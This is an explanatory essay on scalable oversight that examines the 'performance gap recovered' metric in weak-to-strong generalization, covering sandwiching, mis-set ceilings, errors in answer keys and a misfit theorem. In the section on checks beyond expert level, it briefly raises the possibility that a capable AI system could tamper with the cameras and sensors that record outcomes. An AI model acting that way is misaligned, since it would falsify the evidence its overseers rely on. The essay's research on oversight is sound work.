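# Measuring how much of an alignment gap is closed when the true ceiling is unknown

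## The fraction of the gap closed and the ceiling it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most current methods depend on human judges, who rate or compare a model's answers, and training then reinforces the behaviour they rated highly. The standard version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works well while the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where they can't. If a model more able than any person writes a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer can reliably say whether the code does what the user asked, or whether it is safe to run.

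Researchers who work on this problem look for ways to let weak judges train a strong model, and they need to know how well a given way works. Usually it works partly. The model comes out better than its judges, but worse than it would have been with judges who knew all the right answers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) states how much of that distance the model covered:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

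The weak score is the supervisor's own score on the task. The student score is the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling score is the same model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points of a 30-point gap, so PGR, the fraction of the gap closed, is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling model. It can also be negative, if the student does worse than its supervisor, or greater than 1, if the student beats the ceiling model.

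Burns and colleagues introduced the measure, and later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopted both the formula and the experiment behind it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used PGR to compare human researchers, who achieved 0.23, with AI agents, which achieved 0.97.

### Where the correct answers enter

In the experiment behind PGR, Burns and colleagues use a small language model in place of the weak human and a large one in place of the superhuman system, so they need no human judges. Both models are pretrained, meaning they have already learned from a large amount of text. The researchers then run three rounds of finetuning, which is shorter training on one task.

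1. The small model trains on correct answers for half of the dataset. Its accuracy on a separate test set is the weak score. It then labels the other half, mistakes included. Questions that share a passage always go into the same half, which keeps near-copies of the supervisor's training questions out of the material it labels.
2. The large model trains on those weak labels. This is the student.
3. The large model, starting afresh, trains on correct answers. This is the ceiling model.

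The researchers therefore use correct answers to train the supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score all three models on the test set, but not to train the student. This restriction covers even small decisions, such as when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues made that decision by checking the student against held-out weak labels. They also tried stopping when the student's accuracy on the correct answers was highest. This raised PGR, but they called it "cheating" because a supervisor without the answers couldn't do it.

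Correct answers also reach the student less visibly, through the people designing the methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against the correct answers many times while improving their methods. As a safeguard, they kept about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4, out of that process.

A student model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels might simply copy the supervisor, errors included, since that is what the training rewards. The hope is that it can do better because it already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Getting a model to show in its answers what it already knows is usually called elicitation. On this view, the ceiling has a definite meaning, which Burns and colleagues describe intuitively as "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

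The ceiling comes from one training run, with one recipe and one set of labels, and a different run would have given a different ceiling. Burns and colleagues ran into this problem on their reward modelling task, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They gave the student an extra round of training on the text of the replies, with the human preferences removed. This improved the student, but it also improved a model trained on the correct preferences, so they recomputed the ceiling using a model with the same extra training before calculating PGR. With the old ceiling, the student's PGR would have included an improvement that had nothing to do with coping with weak labels.

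A student can also score above the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), also about reward models, compares students with a strong model trained on correct labels. When training and testing used the same kind of data, students trained by one method, ANCHOR, scored on average 0.11 points above that strong model.

When the tests moved to a new kind of data, the same method fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels from the new domain. Weak supervision accounted for only 0.23 of those points, and a strong model trained on correct labels from the old domain would have fallen short by the rest. Either model could reasonably serve as the ceiling, but the gap left to recover is 5.45 points with the first and 0.23 with the second. A PGR figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which correct labels the ceiling model was trained on.

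### Why report a fraction at all

Despite these complications, the fraction of the gap closed has an advantage over the student's raw accuracy, which can't be compared across tasks. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so guessing scores 50%. They also used the reward modelling task and chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best next move and a guess is rarely right. A five-point gain might close most of the gap on one task and very little of it on another. Dividing the gain by the width of the gap puts all the tasks on one scale and lets the researchers report a median over many of them.

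Dividing by the gap can also reverse a ranking. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old vision model that scored 56.6%, to supervise two stronger models.

| Strong model | Student score | Ceiling score | Points gained | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |

The second student is the better classifier by 3.5 points, and anyone who wanted to sort pictures would choose it. Its ceiling is so much higher that more of its potential went unused, which is why its PGR is lower. That makes it the worse result for an alignment researcher, who wants to know how much of a model's ability the supervision failed to bring out.

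A low score on a task has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not apply it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as finetuning on a modest amount of good data, gets it to perform well. A capable model is misaligned on the task if it performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. The ceiling run tests capability, so the ceiling minus the student's score is the part of the failure that better supervision could have repaired, and in this sense PGR measures an *alignment* gap. Without a ceiling, we can't tell whether a student at 75% is a strong model held back by its teacher or a weaker model at the limit of its ability.

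A single number between 0 and 1 is also a convenient target. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Such agents need a score that a program can compute after every attempt, and PGR is one if someone has the correct answers.

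### Sandwiching

The idea of measuring oversight against a better-informed reference predates PGR. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text and could probably give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum, but by default it continued the prompt as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

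The proposed experiment is called "sandwiching" because it places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions. The researchers then try to match that performance using a process that people who cannot code can carry out. In another example, people who know only one language well try to reproduce a French–English translation model that bilingual people trained.

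Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol. The non-experts try to align the model with any tools they like, except help from the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then examine the model and compare it with one aligned under their own careful supervision.

Sandwiching corresponds closely to the PGR setup, and Burns and colleagues note the resemblance. The expert-supervised model is the ceiling, the non-experts' unaided score is the weak score, and their score with the technique under test takes the place of the student score. The main difference is that the ground truth in sandwiching comes from people whom the researchers trust to know better, rather than from a dataset as in a weak-to-strong experiment.

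Daniel Ziegler later listed what a sandwiching project needs in order to work, and the Alignment Newsletter summarised his list. Its running example is a model that answers questions about a document when the human labellers can see only part of it, as if they had read a paper's abstract and the model had read the whole paper.

- **An aligned metric**, meaning some way of telling whether the technique made the model more aligned. In the example, the researchers let people read the full text and see how they answer.
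- **A narrowly superhuman model**, one able to outperform the labellers on this task. Hiding part of the document from the labellers guarantees this artificially; choosing labellers without the relevant expertise is the more natural way.
- **Headroom on the metric.** Simple baseline methods should do badly enough to leave room for improvement. Ideally a larger model would do no better than a smaller one, since that would indicate a failure of alignment and not of ability.
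- **A natural plan of attack**, or some approach with a fair chance of beating the baseline.

The aligned metric comes first because everything else depends on it. Without a trustworthy way of scoring, one cannot establish headroom, or even that the model is better than its labellers. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, remarked that the list puts less emphasis than Cotra did on "fuzzy" tasks, where such metrics are hard to find. Cotra used the word for tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, for which a program cannot generate an adequate signal, and wanted researchers to concentrate on them. Sandwiching allows both a fuzzy task and a trustworthy metric by having experts supply the metric, but this works only while some experts are better than the model.

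### What can be missing

The target setting is the set of tasks PGR is meant to inform us about, where no human can reliably tell whether the model's answer is right. People often say that "ground truth" is unavailable there, but the phrase covers three things that can be missing separately: the answer key (the labels that count as correct), the weak score and the ceiling.

Lacking an answer key is the worst case, because the supervisor's score and the ceiling both depend on it. Without it, nobody can mark the student's answers or the supervisor's, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction can be computed. However, a task can have a good answer key and still have no known ceiling.

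| Task | Answer key | Weak score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong experiment on a benchmark | Yes | Measured | Measured by a separate training run |
| Exam questions, with no experts taking part | Yes | Measured | Published estimates only |
| The board game Go | Yes: a win or a loss | Measurable from games | A trained program serves as a reference; perfect play is unknown |
| Picking stocks better than any analyst | Yes, but only later | Measurable later | Unknown |
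| Reviewing code too complex for any human | No | No | No |

The exam questions come from Bowman and colleagues, who simplified sandwiching for their own first trial by leaving out the experts and using multiple-choice tests with existing answers. This let them score every condition exactly, but they note that without experts they could not easily measure the best performance an expert could have got from the model. They instead reported published estimates of human expert accuracy, 90.0% on one test and 93.5% on the other. The first is a guess at how a hypothetical committee of experts would do. Both figures estimate how well experts answer the questions, whereas the ceiling is how well the model would answer under expert supervision, which could be higher or lower.

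An answer key can sometimes be used to train a ceiling model, but training takes far more answers than scoring does. Bowman and colleagues asked their participants 100 questions in each condition, which is enough to estimate accuracy but would be a thin basis for finetuning a large model. Even where answers are plentiful, as in Go, the trained model is only the best anyone has managed so far. Cotra observes that AlphaGo Zero, which learned from wins and losses, probably makes moves that top players could not even reliably recognise as good. Its score can serve as the ceiling when measuring how much of the gap weaker programs close, but how far it falls short of perfect play is unknown.

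The weak score gets less attention than the ceiling, perhaps because it looks easy to measure. It is easy in experiments, although somebody still has to decide who counts as weak. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants from each of their two tests because those two people beat the model without help and so did not belong in the weak group. In ordinary model training, developers often do not measure the weak score even when they could. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training with little human input, finds that public leaderboards rarely test whether the judge used in training agrees with an independent evaluator. The model's reward can then rise with no new evidence that the model has become generally more capable.

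### Measuring without the answers

Burns and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they introduced PGR. In a footnote to the step that trains the ceiling model, they write that for tasks which superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, "we will not have access to ground truth labels". They use such labels in their experiment "for scientific and evaluation purposes". On this account, researchers use PGR to find out which methods work on tasks with known answers, then apply those methods to tasks without known answers, where PGR cannot be computed.

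Sandwiching has the same structure. Bowman and colleagues say the aim is to develop techniques that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without any feedback from experts. If the programme succeeded, its measurements would no longer be needed.

In an appendix on what to do when there is "no reference model trained on a ground truth signal", Cotra considers how far success in the laboratory should reassure us about the target setting. Cotra starts from the optimistic assumption that if a set of techniques has worked across several domains, and for people at several skill levels, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when the model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This is reasonable for a small step but weaker for a large one. It also rests on the absence of a known reason for failure, which a sandwiching experiment is badly placed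 to discover because all of its data come from below the level of the best humans.

Cotra therefore also suggested checks for use above it. Researchers could give both experts and ordinary people the best available AI assistance, train one model on each group's feedback, and see whether the two models behave alike. For stock-picking, they could compare a model trained on analysts' judgments with one trained in hindsight on which stocks actually rose over a year. They could also develop tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and try to see whether it is doing its best. The first two checks use a proxy for the true ceiling. Cotra is wary of relying on outcomes for long, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them.

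Burns and colleagues instead suggest measuring quantities that need no reference. They propose that a well-elicited model should be consistent across related questions and should disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. Checking the second property in full takes an answer key, but anyone can count how often student and supervisor give the same answer. If they agree on every test question, their scores are equal and PGR is 0, whatever the right answers are. When they agree on only some questions, the agreement rate alone does not determine PGR. Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether a model's errors can be reliably estimated without labels.

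Using a gap fraction outside the laboratory raises two questions. The first is what conclusions the fraction still supports when expert opinion, another model's verdicts or the best result to date replaces the true ceiling or the true answer key. The second is which parts of the fraction, or which bounds on it, one can still compute when there is no acceptable substitute.

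## How a wrong ceiling or answer key changes the fraction

Suppose first that the answer key is correct and only the ceiling is wrong. Write w for the weak score, s for the student score and c for the true ceiling, so that PGR = (s − w) / (c − w). Putting a stand-in ceiling c′ in place of c changes the denominator and nothing else:

measured PGR = true PGR × (c − w) / (c′ − w)

With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a true ceiling of 90%, the results look like this:

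| Ceiling used | Width of the gap (points) | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.375 |
| 90% (true) | 30 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 62% | 2 | 7.5 |
| 58% | −2 | −7.5 |

A ceiling set too low inflates the performance gap recovered (PGR) more than one set too high by the same amount reduces it. If the true gap is 30 points and the method closes 15 of them, the true PGR is 0.5. A ceiling ten points too low raises it to 0.75, while one ten points too high lowers it to 0.375. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to the gap. A ceiling one point too low barely changes PGR when the gap is 30 points, but doubles it when the gap is two points.

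A wrong ceiling doesn't change how methods compare on a single task, as long as c′ is above w. All the methods share the same w and c′, so the error multiplies every PGR by the same factor, and the methods' order and the ratios between their PGRs stay the same. Anthropic's AI agents would still score higher than its human researchers under any ceiling above the weak score, provided both groups worked on the same task with the same models. But the claim that the agents closed nearly the whole gap depends on the ceiling being right.

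Averages over several tasks lack this protection. Suppose two tasks each have a supervisor at 60% and a true ceiling of 90%, but the researcher believes the ceiling on task 2 is 70%.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, true ceilings | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Method B, true ceilings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Method A, task 2 ceiling too low | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Method B, task 2 ceiling too low | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

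Method A is better on average, but the low ceiling triples the PGRs on task 2, where method B happens to do well, so B ranks higher.

If the student beats its supervisor, someone who has an answer key but doubts the ceiling can still put limits on PGR. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the true PGR is at least (s − w) / (100% − w), which is 0.375 in the example. The true ceiling is also at least as high as any score the trained strong model has reached, apart from sampling error, so the PGR computed with that score is an upper limit.

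### Random errors in the answer key

Now suppose that the key itself has mistakes in it. On a yes/no task, let the key be wrong on a fraction e of the items, chosen at random, and let a model have true accuracy a. The key marks the model as correct in two cases. Either both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the items, or both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e of them, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. Adding these gives

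measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

The same rule applies to all three models. Subtracting one score from another removes the added e, and dividing one difference by another removes the factor (1 − 2e), so PGR does not change. With 10% of the key wrong, scores of 60%, 75% and 90% become 58%, 70% and 82%, and PGR is 12/24 instead of 15/30, which is still 0.5. The result also holds for questions with more than two options if the key's wrong answers are random.

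To estimate PGR with a faulty key, a researcher must take all three scores from that key. If the researcher marks the supervisor and the student with the faulty key but takes the 90% ceiling from elsewhere, as with the published estimates of expert accuracy that Bowman and colleagues used, PGR falls to 12/32, or 0.375. The test set must also be large enough, because errors in the key narrow the gap. With 40% of the key wrong, a 30-point gap shrinks to six points, and on 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

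Mistakes in training labels are a different problem because they change the model, not just its score. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) analyze a simplified case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. They treat finetuning as linear regression on features learned in pretraining, with random noise of variance σ² in the labels, and measure every model's error against the true function. The noise then adds σ² × d / (number of labels) to the ceiling model's error, where d is the number of dimensions the strong model uses for the task. So the ceiling depends on the number of labels and how clean they are, and it reaches "everything the strong model knows" only in the limit.

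The size of this effect is easy to see by putting numbers into their formulas. In one of their synthetic experiments the strong model uses 100 dimensions and the weak model 200, with an overlap of 10. Suppose the supervisor trains on 400 noisy labels and then labels 1,000 new questions for the student. If noise is the only source of error, the supervisor's error is 1.005σ² and the student's is 0.146σ². What PGR this amounts to depends on the model at the top of the gap:

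| Model used as the ceiling | Its error | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model trained on the 400 original labels | 0.334σ² | 1.28 |
| Strong model trained on all 1,400 questions with their original labels | 0.071σ² | 0.92 |
| A perfect model | 0 | 0.855 |

The noise level σ² cancels here because every model's labels derive from the same noisy source. It would not cancel if the supervisor were a person who had never seen the key. Noise in the ceiling model's training labels would then lower c without changing w or s, which would raise PGR.

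Dong and colleagues also use a ratio that needs no ceiling. They divide the error of the strong model trained directly on the small labelled set by the student's error, which gives 2.3 in this example. A value above 1 means that weak supervision produced a lower error than training directly on those labels. Calculating the ratio still requires the true answers, since both errors are distances from them.

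### Errors that the key shares with a model

Random mistakes in an answer key are harmless, but most mistakes are probably not random. People who write answer keys tend to err on hard or misleading items, and models get those wrong too.

To see what this does, look only at the items on which the key is wrong. On a yes/no task, a model that gives the true answer to such an item loses a mark, and a model that makes the same mistake as the key gains one. If a model gives the true answer to a fraction r of these items, then

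measured accuracy = a + e(1 − 2r)

If r is the same for all three models, their scores all move by the same amount and PGR doesn't change. Differences in r distort PGR, and the worst case is an answer key that contains the same mistakes as the supervisor's answers.

Suppose that on a test of 1,000 items the weak model truly gets 70% right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, so the true PGR is 0.5. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on 100 items that the weak model gets wrong and the other two get right. The weak model's score rises to 80%, while the student's falls to 70% and the ceiling model's to 80%. The student now scores 10 points below the weak model, and PGR is undefined because the weak and ceiling models have the same score. If the 100 mistakes had been random, the scores would have been 66%, 74% and 82%, and PGR would have stayed at 0.5.

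Far fewer mistakes are enough to ruin the measurement:

| Key errors shared with the weak model | Weak score | Student score | Ceiling score | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 25 | 72.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 0.33 |
| 50 | 75% | 75% | 85% | 0 |
| 75 | 77.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% | −1 |
| 100 | 80% | 70% | 80% | undefined |
| 150 | 85% | 65% | 75% | 2 |

With 50 shared errors, or one item in twenty, a method that closed half the gap appears to have closed none of it, and the problem can't be detected from the scores. With 150 shared errors, the student has the lowest score of the three, yet PGR is 2 because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

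The bias can also favour the student. If the key is wrong on 50 items where the student gives the same wrong answer, and the supervisor and the ceiling model answer those items correctly, the supervisor scores 65%, the student and the ceiling model both score 85%, and the measured PGR is 1.0.

The direction of the bias depends on who or what wrote the key. When people supervise the model and similar people write the key, the key is likely to repeat the supervisor's mistakes and make PGR too low. A key written by another AI model is more likely to repeat the student's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' errors grow more alike as the models improve, which would make this repetition even more likely.

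### A ceiling that better training would raise

Experiments with real models have the same problems. The most common is probably an under-elicited ceiling model, meaning one whose training did not bring out its full ability. Its score is too low, so the gap looks narrower than it is and the student seems to have closed a larger share of it.

A side experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much the ceiling depends on the training method. On a subset of their language tasks, they trained a linear probe on correct answers. The probe, a simple classifier that reads the strong model's internal activations without changing the model, averaged 72%. Finetuning the whole model on correct answers averaged 82%. Both methods used the strong model and correct answers, so either score could serve as the ceiling. For a hypothetical supervisor at 62% and a student at 70%, PGR would be 0.8 with the probe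 as the ceiling and 0.4 with the finetuned model.

Finetuning on correct answers does not guarantee a good ceiling either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a strong Llama reward model scored 89.28% on the test questions of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful replies, after training on correct labels from the same dataset. When it was trained instead on correct labels from RAIL, a different dataset less than a third of the size, it scored 96.48% on the same questions. Among the students trained with ordinary weak supervision or with ANCHOR, the paper's own method, the best scored 91.41%, and its supervisor scored 85.92%. That student's PGR is 163% with the usual ceiling of 89.28%, but 52% if the ceiling is 96.48%.

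A PGR above 1 is often a sign of this problem. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on mathematics problems in two stages. They sampled ten answers per question from the weak model and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained the strong model on these, had it answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets.

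With Llama 3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, PGR rose from 7.19% under ordinary weak supervision to 120.50%. With Deepseek models on the harder MATH problems, it rose from 65.85% to 126.83%. The ceiling models trained only on the correct solutions, with no second round in which the strong model supplied its own answers, so a PGR above 100% doesn't mean the students exceeded the strong model's capability. Burns and colleagues raised their ceiling when they gave the student extra training, and a comparable adjustment here might have brought PGR back below 100%.

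The margins are also small. The accuracies and PGRs that Shi and colleagues report imply a ceiling of about 80.4% on GSM8K. The student scored 81.5%, or roughly 15 more questions correct out of 1,319. On MATH, the Deepseek student beat the ceiling by about 11 questions out of 500. Both results are the best of several filter settings, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores pushes the figure up.

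### Knowledge that only the supervisor has

Even the performance of a perfectly elicited strong model may not be the true ceiling, because a student could also learn from its supervisor, which is weaker overall but can be right on questions that the strong model gets wrong. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge. They looked for it in 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the yes/no tasks that Burns and colleagues used. The supervisors had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

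| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before weak supervision | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Items that the supervisor or the strong model trained on correct answers gets right | 89.2% |

The last row shows the ceiling that Goel and colleagues propose, which counts an item as solved if either model solves it. These averages give a PGR of about 46% with the usual ceiling (3.3 of 7.1 points) and 33% with theirs (3.3 of 10.0).

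Their evidence that students learn from the supervisor's extra knowledge comes from sorting the test items into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers were each right. When only the strong model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It must have got those answers from its own abilities, since the supervisor's were wrong. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. When both were wrong, it was right about 12% of the time, which is close to the 10–11% of answers that change by chance when a model is retrained on a different random half of the data. The 42.2% is well above that, so the student probably did learn some of what the supervisor knew. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect, because items on which two models disagree are likely to be borderline, and answers to those change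 more easily than average.

The pattern of gains also supports this, since students improved more on tasks where their mistakes had initially differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

It is much less clear whether any model could reach 89.2%. On a yes/no task, whenever two models disagree, one of them is right, so the combined ceiling counts every disagreement as a success. Two models that guess independently at random would have a combined ceiling of 75%, although each would be right only half the time. To reach the combined ceiling, a student would have to side with the correct model in every disagreement, and nothing in its training indicates which model that is.

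The flip rate gives a rough check on how much of the increase in the ceiling comes from the supervisor's knowledge. If 10% of answers flip between two training runs of the same strong model, and half of those flips turn a wrong answer into a right one, then the combined ceiling of the two runs is about five points above either run alone. Adding the supervisor's answers raised the ceiling by only 2.9 points, so the increase need not reflect any special knowledge the supervisor has.

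The combined figure isn't a strict upper limit either, since a student can be right where both models are wrong. It seems best to treat 33% as the PGR if a student could make perfect use of both models, and 46% as the PGR against a score a model actually reached. There is some reason to think the student could improve. On its training questions, it was right on 59% of the items that only the supervisor got right, compared with 42.2% on new questions, so it absorbed many of the supervisor's correct answers without learning to generalise from them.

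Goel and colleagues concluded that the usual ceiling was unreliable and instead reported the student's improvement over its own starting point. This changes the bottom of the gap as well as the top. Measured from the strong model's initial 75.1%, the student covered 66% of the distance to the usual ceiling and 52% of the distance to the combined one. The same experiment can therefore give 33%, 46%, 52% or 66%. A full set of supervisors would probably have lowered all four figures, because Goel and colleagues left out three weak models whose labels had made the student worse on some tasks.

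### Gaps too small to divide by

PGR requires the strong model, when given correct answers, to clearly beat the supervisor, which does not always happen. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The supervisor scored 89.4%, slightly above the ceiling model's 89.1%.

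They treated PGR as invalid here and left the cells blank, which was wise because a better student gets a lower PGR when the ceiling is below the weak score. Their ordinary student scored 86.6%, below both the supervisor and the ceiling, and the formula would have given it a PGR of about +9. A second student, trained only on the half of the data where the supervisor's answers were most consistent, scored 90.0% and beat both, but its PGR would have been −2.

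*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that this can happen for a systematic reason. In its theoretical model, the task is to find one direction in a space with a very large number of dimensions. A strong model without pretraining starts in a random direction, which has almost no overlap with the right one, and the noise in training overwhelms the small signal. It learns nothing useful even from correct labels. The supervisor does better because it has some fixed overlap with the right direction. The ceiling is low in this case because the strong model has little knowledge to elicit.

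Small positive gaps also distort the PGR. In Guo and Yang's experiments, a student on GSM8K lost 2.4 points relative to its supervisor and had a PGR of −2.43. Another, on a test of ethical judgement, lost 11.8 points but had a similar PGR, −2.25, because its loss was divided by a wider gap.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports the most extreme values, with PGR ranging from about −1,600% to 4,200%. With Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor averaged 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. The gap of 0.08 points is about one question in a test set of 1,222, and much smaller than the variation between training runs. One student gained 1.23 points, which gives a PGR of 1,537.5%.

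The 4,200% belongs to a student trained with SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes out reasons and the weak model uses them to choose the label. The student gained 3.36 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but scored 8.49 points below its supervisor on another dataset about harmful replies. The paper therefore reports gains in points alongside PGR. Such extreme values would dominate any average of PGRs that included them. A median, which Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks, is less sensitive to them.

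### Ceilings from a different domain

When a model has to work on a new kind of data, the ceiling model can train on correct labels from the old data (the source) or the new (the target), and the choice matters for every method in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, not only for ANCHOR. The paper splits each student's shortfall on the target into two parts:

shortfall = (target-trained score − source-trained score) + (source-trained score − student score)

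The first bracket is the cost of moving to new data, and the second is the cost of weak supervision. Averaged over 24 combinations of models and datasets, the results in percentage points are:

| Method | Total shortfall | Cost of new data | Cost of weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak supervision | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Added reward for confident answers | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
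| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

ANCHOR penalises the student when its internal representations move far from those it had after pretraining. It improves on ordinary weak supervision by 0.92 points, which removes 80% of the shortfall if the source-trained model is the ceiling, but only 14% if the target-trained model is.

After training on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, a weak Llama model scored 52.96% on a similar set called Anthropic Helpful. The student, trained with ANCHOR, scored 61.15%. Its PGR depends on which strong model is used as the ceiling. A strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 60.98%, which gives a PGR of 1.02. One trained on correct Anthropic Helpful labels scored 72.64%, which gives a PGR of 0.42.

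The source-trained ceiling is the right one for judging a weak supervision method, because it differs from the student only in the quality of its labels. The target-trained ceiling matters more to anyone who intends to use the reward model on the new data. But the datasets differ in who or what produced the labels and by what criteria. For example, people compared the replies in Anthropic Helpful, while UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. A model trained on the target labels learns the habits of those particular judges as well as anything more general, so some of the 5.22 points may reflect agreement with the judges rather than better judgement.

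If correct labels exist only for easier tasks in the target setting, the source-trained ceiling is the only one anyone can train. In the HelpSteer3 example, using that ceiling would have shown the student closing slightly more than the whole gap, even though the same strong model scored 11.5 points higher when trained with labels for the new data.

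## What theory can bound without an answer key

On a yes/no task, a student can gain or lose ground on its supervisor only where the two disagree. If they disagree on a fraction D of the questions, and the student is right on a fraction p of those, then

student score − weak score = D × (2p − 1)

If a student and supervisor disagree on 25% of questions, their accuracies differ by at most 25 percentage points. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%, the student must have been right in 80% of the disagreements. Measuring the disagreement rate, D, doesn't require an answer key, but measuring p, the share of disagreements in which the student is right, does. Theorists have looked for assumptions that could replace a measurement of p, and for other observable quantities from which it might be inferred.

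### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which every disagreement counts in the student's favour. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The distance between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs, and a model's error is its distance from the true function. The misfit is the distance between the trained student and its supervisor, which anyone can measure on new, unlabelled questions. Their theorem is

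student error ≤ weak error − misfit

It assumes nothing about the supervisor, but it needs three conditions on the strong model:

1. Training leaves the model's representation (the features it computes from each input) fixed, and only chooses a function to put on top of it. The available functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. All linear functions of the features form such a set.
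2. The true function is in that set.
3. The student is the function in the set that lies closest to the supervisor, over the whole distribution of questions.

The proof is short. Write T for the true function, W for the supervisor, S for the student, d for the distance and E for the average over questions. For any t between 0 and 1, the function S + t(T − S) lies on the straight line from S to T, so by convexity it is in the set. Since S is the closest function to W, moving along this line cannot bring it any closer:

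d(S + t(T − S), W) ≥ d(S, W)

Expanding the square and cancelling d(S, W) from both sides leaves

2t × E[(S − W)(T − S)] + t² × d(S, T) ≥ 0

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that E[(S − W)(T − S)] cannot be negative. The weak error expands in the same way:

d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2 × E[(S − W)(T − S)]

The last term is zero or positive, so the weak error is at least the student error plus the misfit. This is Pythagoras' theorem for a triangle whose angle at S is at least a right angle. If the set contains all linear functions of the features, the angle is exactly a right angle and the gain equals the misfit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on this case.

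### A lower limit on PGR

In terms of errors, PGR is (weak error − student error) / (weak error − ceiling error). The true function is in the strong model's set, so with enough correct labels the model would find it, and the ceiling's error is zero. The theorem then gives

PGR ≥ misfit / weak error

The formula no longer includes the ceiling, but it still includes the weak error, which can't be measured without an answer key. An upper bound on the weak error is enough, because dividing the misfit by a larger number gives a smaller result, which is still a valid lower limit on PGR.

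A toy example from Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supplies some numbers. The correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to y, while the weak model's main feature mixes y with noise, in proportions that leave the weak model with an error of 0.40. The student trained on its labels ends up predicting 0.6y, which has an error of 0.16. The misfit works out at 0.24, exactly the gain, and PGR is 0.6. Someone who knows only the misfit and an upper bound on the weak error can conclude the following:

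| Upper bound on the weak error | Guaranteed PGR |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (the true value) | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 |

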